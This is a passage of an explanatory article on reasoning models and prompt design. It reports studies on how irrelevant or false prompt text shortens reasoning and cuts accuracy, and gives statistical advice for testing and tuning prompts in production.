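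| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 (11,121) | 78.0 (7,619) | 73.2 (4,669) | 70.7 (7,635) |

The second covers IMOAnswerBench, 400 olympiad math problems:

| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After an earlier turn | One of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28,771) | 67.8 (16,415) | 67.0 (17,404) | 62.4 (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9,240) | 67.0 (6,252) | 71.0 (7,530) | 52.8 (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24,180) | 64.0 (11,876) | 69.3 (19,831) | 64.0 (17,408) |
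| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 (23,090) | 80.3 (19,879) | 82.5 (21,693) | 67.0 (13,653) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29,615) | 70.8 (23,380) | 72.8 (30,421) | 65.0 (19,630) |

The traces got shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the effect on accuracy varied widely. When the science questions followed Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b's traces were 66% shorter and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash's traces were 74% shorter after an earlier turn, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. On programming problems, the Shakespeare text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by about a quarter and gpt-oss-120b's by about a third, but accuracy fell by only 2 points and 1 point, respectively. On the olympiad problems, accuracy fell most in the two-problem setting, but that setting also gave the models more work, so it is a less clean test of unrelated text.

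Problem difficulty explains some of this variation. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each on two models, the loss after Shakespeare text occurred mainly on the medium and hard problems. For easy questions, a shorter trace may simply save tokens.

The shortening starts well below 64,000 tokens of extra text. On MATH-500, a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, which is worrying because even a modest production prompt is that long. The long passage shortened them by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With thinking off, the model's visible reasoning shrank by 19%. So the extra text shortened prompted reasoning less than built-in reasoning, at least in this model.

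The added text was in the user's message or the chat history, never in a system prompt. Qwen3-32B's traces contained few remarks about the Shakespeare play, all describing it as irrelevant to the problem. Lemmas and proofs from olympiad math had nearly the same effect as the play, so the subject of the text doesn't seem to matter much. Rules might even lengthen the trace, because a model can't dismiss them as irrelevant, and some of the Gemini responses in Eliav's test seemed to contain long checks of the rules.

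### Less checking

Most of the missing reasoning is the checking a model does on its work. On MATH-500, when Shakespeare text came before the problem, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but the rest of the trace was 36% shorter.

To find out whether the surrounding text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took traces that were almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write those tokens again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The rest of the trace stayed the same. The table shows how often the new ending finished the trace or contained a word that often introduces a check:

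| Shakespeare in the prompt | Trace ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

In one case, the model had found that 196 has nine divisors. It checked the answer once more when the prompt contained no Shakespeare, but gave its final answer without that check when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of it. Nine is correct, so skipping the check did no harm here, but it would leave a mistake uncorrected.

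The models also became more confident. When asked to rate traces it had written with Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3-32B gave its highest rating to 41.2% of them if the prompt now contained only the problem, and to 85.4% if the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. This confidence may be why it checked less, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

Forcing another check recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces from the olympiad problems. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they removed it before the check. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with Shakespeare and 69.3% without it, still well below the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone. So the extra text also seems to make each check less effective.

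Training produced a similar result. After fine-tuning on problems surrounded by irrelevant text, a version of Olmo-3-7B produced reasoning traces that were nearly as long with a Shakespeare passage as without one. It still scored lower with the passage (93.8%) than without it (96.1%), so shorter traces can't be the only cause of the errors.

### Asking for more effort

A developer might try to restore the lost reasoning with a stronger instruction. Rodionov and colleagues tested a prompt that demanded the maximum possible effort, including every alternative and edge case. Their standard prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the difference is the benefit of asking for more. This experiment has all four of the figures that the retained benefit requires. The scores are percentages on the olympiad problems:

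| Model | Alone: standard | Alone: maximum effort | Shakespeare: standard | Shakespeare: maximum effort | Benefit alone | Benefit after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 70.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 73.9 | 64.0 | 61.8 | +0.1 | −2.2 |

The researchers conclude that prompting has a limited effect. This is clearly true of trace length, since Shakespeare shortened gpt-oss-120b's traces by 51% with either prompt. The accuracy results are more encouraging for two models, which gained more from the instruction in the long prompt than in the short one, but the gains are only about 11 and 16 problems out of 400, and the researchers reported the best of several wordings. Qwen3.5-27B's traces after Shakespeare were also slightly shorter with the effort prompt, so its gain did not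 come from longer reasoning.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, found no benefit from such instructions. They trained Resonance-8B, based on Qwen3-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, and then told it to commit to its first well-supported answer, to consider alternatives, or to think more before answering. After the first stage of training, its reasoning traces averaged 488 tokens with no instruction, 451 with the instruction to commit and 651 with the instruction to think more. But none of the instructions raised accuracy at any of the three training stages, and most lowered it by up to about a point.

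This model may be unusually hard to steer. It learned from another model's traces, which rarely included any reconsideration, and the share of its own traces with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" fell from 100% to 13%. Telling it to consider alternatives made such phrases 2.4 times as frequent, but the model didn't solve more problems. More apparent checking in a trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

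### False statements in the prompt

A short false statement can reduce the benefit of reasoning more than a long irrelevant one. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, with thinking on and off, on 6,828 school science and language questions. They put one or two snippets of about 35 tokens each before the question. One question asks which figure of speech is used in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant anymore because it is too crowded. The answer is a paradox, but a misleading snippet defines a paradox as an exaggeration.

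| Snippets | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Benefit of thinking | Benefit for Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35% | 96.22% | +9.87 | +12.96 |
| One helpful | 90.28% | 97.06% | +6.78 | +7.67 |
| One irrelevant | 85.52% | 94.73% | +9.21 | +9.24 |
| One misleading | 76.20% | 79.87% | +3.67 | +1.45 |
| Two misleading | 74.87% | 77.03% | +2.16 | −1.11 |

For Qwen3-8B, thinking retained 93% of its benefit with the irrelevant snippet but only 22% with two misleading ones. The snippets were about equally long, so their content must explain the difference. The benefit also shrank with the helpful snippet, but harmlessly, because that snippet left fewer mistakes for thinking to correct.

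Thinking gave the better score in every row of Zhao and colleagues' table except the last one for Hunyuan-7B. Accuracy started higher with thinking on but fell further with false information, and they describe thinking as a double-edged sword that makes this damage worse.

The experiment may fairly represent what happens when a production prompt contains outdated facts. The system prompt is normally the authority on a company's prices or policies, so the model has good reason to trust it. If the prompt gives the wrong refund period, careful reasoning will often lead to the wrong refund.

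### What developers now recommend

The Decoder reports that OpenAI advised against using "think step by step" with its early o-series reasoning models because they already reasoned without it. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* extends this advice to whole prompts. It recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it, which usually works better than a prompt full of procedures. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests reconsidering lines such as "be concise", since the model writes more concisely by default.

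According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that newer models can do without much of a long prompt, at least for coding. It doesn't show which instructions were unnecessary, or whether a customer-service agent could do without as many. For Fable 5, Anthropic also advises developers to re-evaluate which instructions and tools they still need. The model adjusts its amount of thinking automatically, and developers can't set a thinking budget.

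Prompted reasoning is still useful when a product runs with reasoning turned off, for example to reply faster. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 says prompts can bring out more careful reasoning even in the mode without reasoning tokens. The guide's sample prompt tells the model to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result, which is very close to ReAct.

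## How can a method be tested inside the prompt where it will run?

A developer can run the product's own questions through short and long versions of the prompt, each with and without the reasoning instruction. Detecting anything smaller than a large loss takes hundreds of questions. If the method loses its benefit in the long prompt, further changes to that prompt can help find the cause. A developer can also tune the instructions inside the full prompt instead of using an existing method, but the gains usually shrink on new requests and on other models.

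### Setting up the test

The test questions should resemble the requests the product receives. For an airline assistant, that means questions about refunds, baggage and flight changes in realistic proportions, plus some rare and difficult cases. Each question needs a known correct outcome.

The short prompt should leave out the rules on role, style and format, but it must keep every fact and policy rule that the right answer depends on. If only the long prompt forbids changes to basic economy tickets, for example, the model will fail with the short one because it lacks that rule. The versions without the method should drop only the lines that ask for reasoning.

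The model settings should match those of the deployed product, because small differences can matter. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its coding agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium after internal tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence. It reversed the change a month later, after users complained (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get more repeatable answers, because this changes the model's behavior and can even make the average score less certain.

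The software around the prompt can also affect the answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo describes a bug in InterviewMate that matched "should i walk or drive" to "tell me about yourself" because both have 22 characters. Such errors, together with a loose matching threshold, let the product return a stored answer without calling the model. A tester should check the logs to confirm that the model received the prompt.

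### How many trials the comparison needs

The interaction is the difference between the two benefits:

interaction = benefit(long) − benefit(short)

A negative value means the method helps less in the long prompt. Unlike the retained benefit, this measure still makes sense when the short-prompt benefit is close to zero.

Suppose each of the four versions gets n independent trials, and p is the accuracy in a given version. The variance of each measured accuracy is p(1 − p) ÷ n, and the four variances add up. If all four accuracies are near 50%, the total is 4 × 0.25 ÷ n, or 1 ÷ n. The 95% margin is then:

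margin ≈ 1.96 ÷ √n

| Trials per version | Total trials | Margin for the interaction | Margin for the benefit in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | ±44 points | ±31 points |
| 100 | 400 | ±20 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | 1,600 | ±10 points | ±7 points |

In case A, the invented example given at the start, the benefit fell from 30 points to 6, an interaction of −24. That result could easily be chance with 20 trials per version but would be fairly clear with 100. A developer who only wants to know whether to keep the method can skip the short prompt and use the last column.

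These margins rely on a normal approximation, which works poorly in small samples and near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that it gives an interval of zero width when a model gets all or none of the questions right, as in several of Jo's conditions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which both run from about 0% to 16% for 0 correct answers out of 20. For the interaction, a developer can draw the four accuracies many times from their Bayesian distributions, calculate the interaction each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

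### Why repeating one question is not enough

Repeated trials of one question show only how reliably the model answers that question. Jo's 100 extra runs of the short prompt made the car wash result more certain, but they provided no evidence about how the model would do on other questions.

Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a test has n questions and K answers to each, then:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ K) ÷ n

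More repeats reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes the variance 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. With those values, a budget of 100 answers gives these standard errors for one accuracy figure:

| How the 100 answers are spent | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 question, 100 times | 29 points |
| 25 questions, 4 times each | 7 points |
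| 100 questions, once each | 5 points |

Near-copies of a question also add less information than new questions. Miller found on one reading test that when several questions are about the same passage, the true standard error can be more than three times the estimate that treats them as independent. Using 20 rewordings of one baggage request would cause the same kind of error.

Repeats are more useful once every question appears in all four versions. The developer can then calculate the interaction for each question, averaged over repeats, and measure how much it varies between questions. This removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models and 164 programming problems. The smallest reliably detectable difference is 11 points with separate samples, 8 with the same questions, and between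 2 and 4 when results are also averaged over repeats. A comparison of prompts should benefit in a similar way, though the size of the improvement depends on the product.

### Finding the cause of a loss

Once the test shows a loss, the developer can change one thing at a time in the long prompt and measure the benefit again:

| Change | If the benefit returns | If it stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one group of rules | That group interfered | Another group interfered, or several do the same damage |
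| Move the reasoning instruction to the end | Its position mattered | Other rules conflict with it, or the prompt changes how the model understands the question |
| Ask for the reasoning before the answer | The model was committing to an answer too early | The model misses the point even when it reasons first |
| Replace the rules with neutral text of equal length | The content of the rules caused the loss | Length caused at least part of it |
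| Run an earlier version of the prompt | Something added later caused the loss | The cause was already there |

Each variant needs runs with and without the reasoning instruction, since a change may just make the task easier.

Anthropic found a harmful rule in Claude Code's prompt by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests. The rule, added in April 2026, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one of the broader tests showed that the limit caused a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the rule four days after its release. Anthropic attributed the damage to the limit in combination with other prompt changes, so removing a single line may not always reveal the problem. If two rules each push the model to answer immediately,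 deleting either one may change nothing. Adding rules to the short prompt one group at a time can catch such cases.

Removing rules can also lower accuracy. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) tested prompts that an automatic method had already tuned. Across five datasets, removing the response format lowered scores by an average of 0.035, and removing the role lowered them by an average of 0.029. The tuning had kept these rules, so they were probably more useful than average.

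The results of moving the reasoning instruction are harder to interpret. Jo proposes putting STAR first, in the middle and last, and argues that failure in the last position would point to a conflict between instructions. But the interview role could also cause that failure by changing how the model interprets the question. Success in the last position wouldn't rule out a conflict either, because a late instruction might override the earlier ones.

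Choosing the neutral filler text also takes care, because Shakespeare passages shortened reasoning models' traces. Using several kinds of filler would make the result more reliable.

For InterviewMate, Jo suggests recovering old prompts from the product's version history to see when STAR stopped working. A sudden drop would point to whatever the developer added at that stage, while a gradual decline would fit the idea that rules dilute each other. All the versions should run on the same model, or the effect of a model update could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

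Ten such comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if they were independent. A developer should therefore confirm the most promising change on new questions.

### Tuning the instructions in place

A developer who can improve the full prompt directly has less need to find a cause. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, to write system prompts for a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger model, which was left unchanged, attempted tasks with each prompt, and its success rate was the reward for training the smaller one.

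They compared this with GEPA, a method from *GEPA* (2025). GEPA has a language model read records of the agent's attempts, diagnose the failures in words and propose edits. It tests the edited prompts and keeps a varied set of the best ones. These are the success rates on τ-bench:

| Domain | Starting prompt | GEPA | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.91% | 82.60% | 91.30% |
| Airline | 65.27% | 79.16% | 83.33% |

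This was a simplified version of τ-bench without the simulated customer. The first message contained everything the agent needed, including details the customer would originally have left out, such as an order number. The agent still had to follow the policy and make several dependent tool calls, but it didn't have to find out what the customer wanted, so the scores are not comparable with those for ReAct or the think tool.

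The learned prompts kept the policy and added a fixed order of work. The retail prompt made the agent:

1. identify the customer
2. retrieve the customer's profile and every order
3. find the item in question
4. choose the action from the order's status, for example an exchange if the order has arrived
5. find an available replacement, if the customer wants one
6. check the payment method, including any gift card balance
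7. collect all the items in one list before making the only permitted change

Under the airline prompt, the agent had to keep opening reservations until one matched the customer's description exactly, instead of assuming the first was right. It also had to search for flights before any booking or change, and to upgrade the cabin and change flights in separate steps. According to Sayana and colleagues, GEPA's airline prompt relied more on a required thinking tool, which used more tokens.

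These instructions are much more specific than "think step by step", and they refer to the product's own tools and records. The learned retail prompt was longer than the one it replaced, so adding text doesn't always lower accuracy. But we can't tell how much the reasoning steps contributed, because training changed many lines at once. Sayana and colleagues present the single list and the separate cabin upgrade as discoveries, but the first prompts they print already include the list and, at least for basic economy tickets, the upgrade.

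The retail test set may also have been small, since the scores match 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23. If it had only 23 tasks, the learned prompt beat GEPA by two tasks and the starting prompt by four, and chance could explain either difference.

### Fitting the test instead of the task

A tuned prompt can improve results more on the questions used to choose it than on other questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune the two system prompts of a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations. They tuned the prompts on 24 tasks, chose the best version using another 24, and tested it on 500 tasks about other topics. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the answer is correct and the citations are sound.

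| | Original prompts | Chosen prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tasks used to choose | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 tasks on new topics | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The gain on new topics appeared in all three runs of the tuning process, but it was only about 40% of the gain on the selection tasks. The two prompts had grown from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of the new text was an answer key to training questions. The answer key did not improve scores, even on the questions it covered. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two gains came mostly from choosing the winning candidate on a few tasks with a noisy score. Two even longer candidates did worse. A handwritten version of the useful rules reproduced most of the improvement, so a developer can keep the general rules and delete the memorized answers.

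Other experiments found similar problems with small test sets. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 tuned prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions that guided the tuning and 5.2 on new ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 66.7% on 24 examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 others.

Holding back some questions for a final test helps only if they differ enough from the ones used in tuning. *TextReg* (2026) warns that a prompt full of narrow instructions can keep doing well on new questions of the same kind while getting worse on harder or slightly different ones. For an airline assistant, the final test should therefore include routes, fare problems and policy exceptions that were not used in tuning.

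A broad test also has to cover the product's different jobs. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested generic prompt additions on two small models. Stricter output instructions helped both models extract data. But when general rules were appended to the user's message, Qwen 2.5 7B passed only 9 of 30 cases that required answering from sources with citations, down from 26. Commey recommends rerunning a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases after every change, which is enough to detect a drop this large but too few to measure a small interaction.

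### Fitting one model

Instructions tuned for one model may do little for another. Sayana and colleagues tuned a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a task of finding the first mistake in a record of bracket matching. The prompt raised that model's accuracy by 28 points, but the larger Pro model's by only 7.5 and the smaller Flash-lite's by 5. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned system prompts among 11 models on a language-inference task, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%.

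Some prompts do transfer well between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for the model Jev 1.13 raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%, more than any prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself did. A developer can't tell in advance whether a prompt will transfer, so a model update is a reason to repeat the test even if the prompt hasn't changed. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model, and uses instructions written for one model only with that model.
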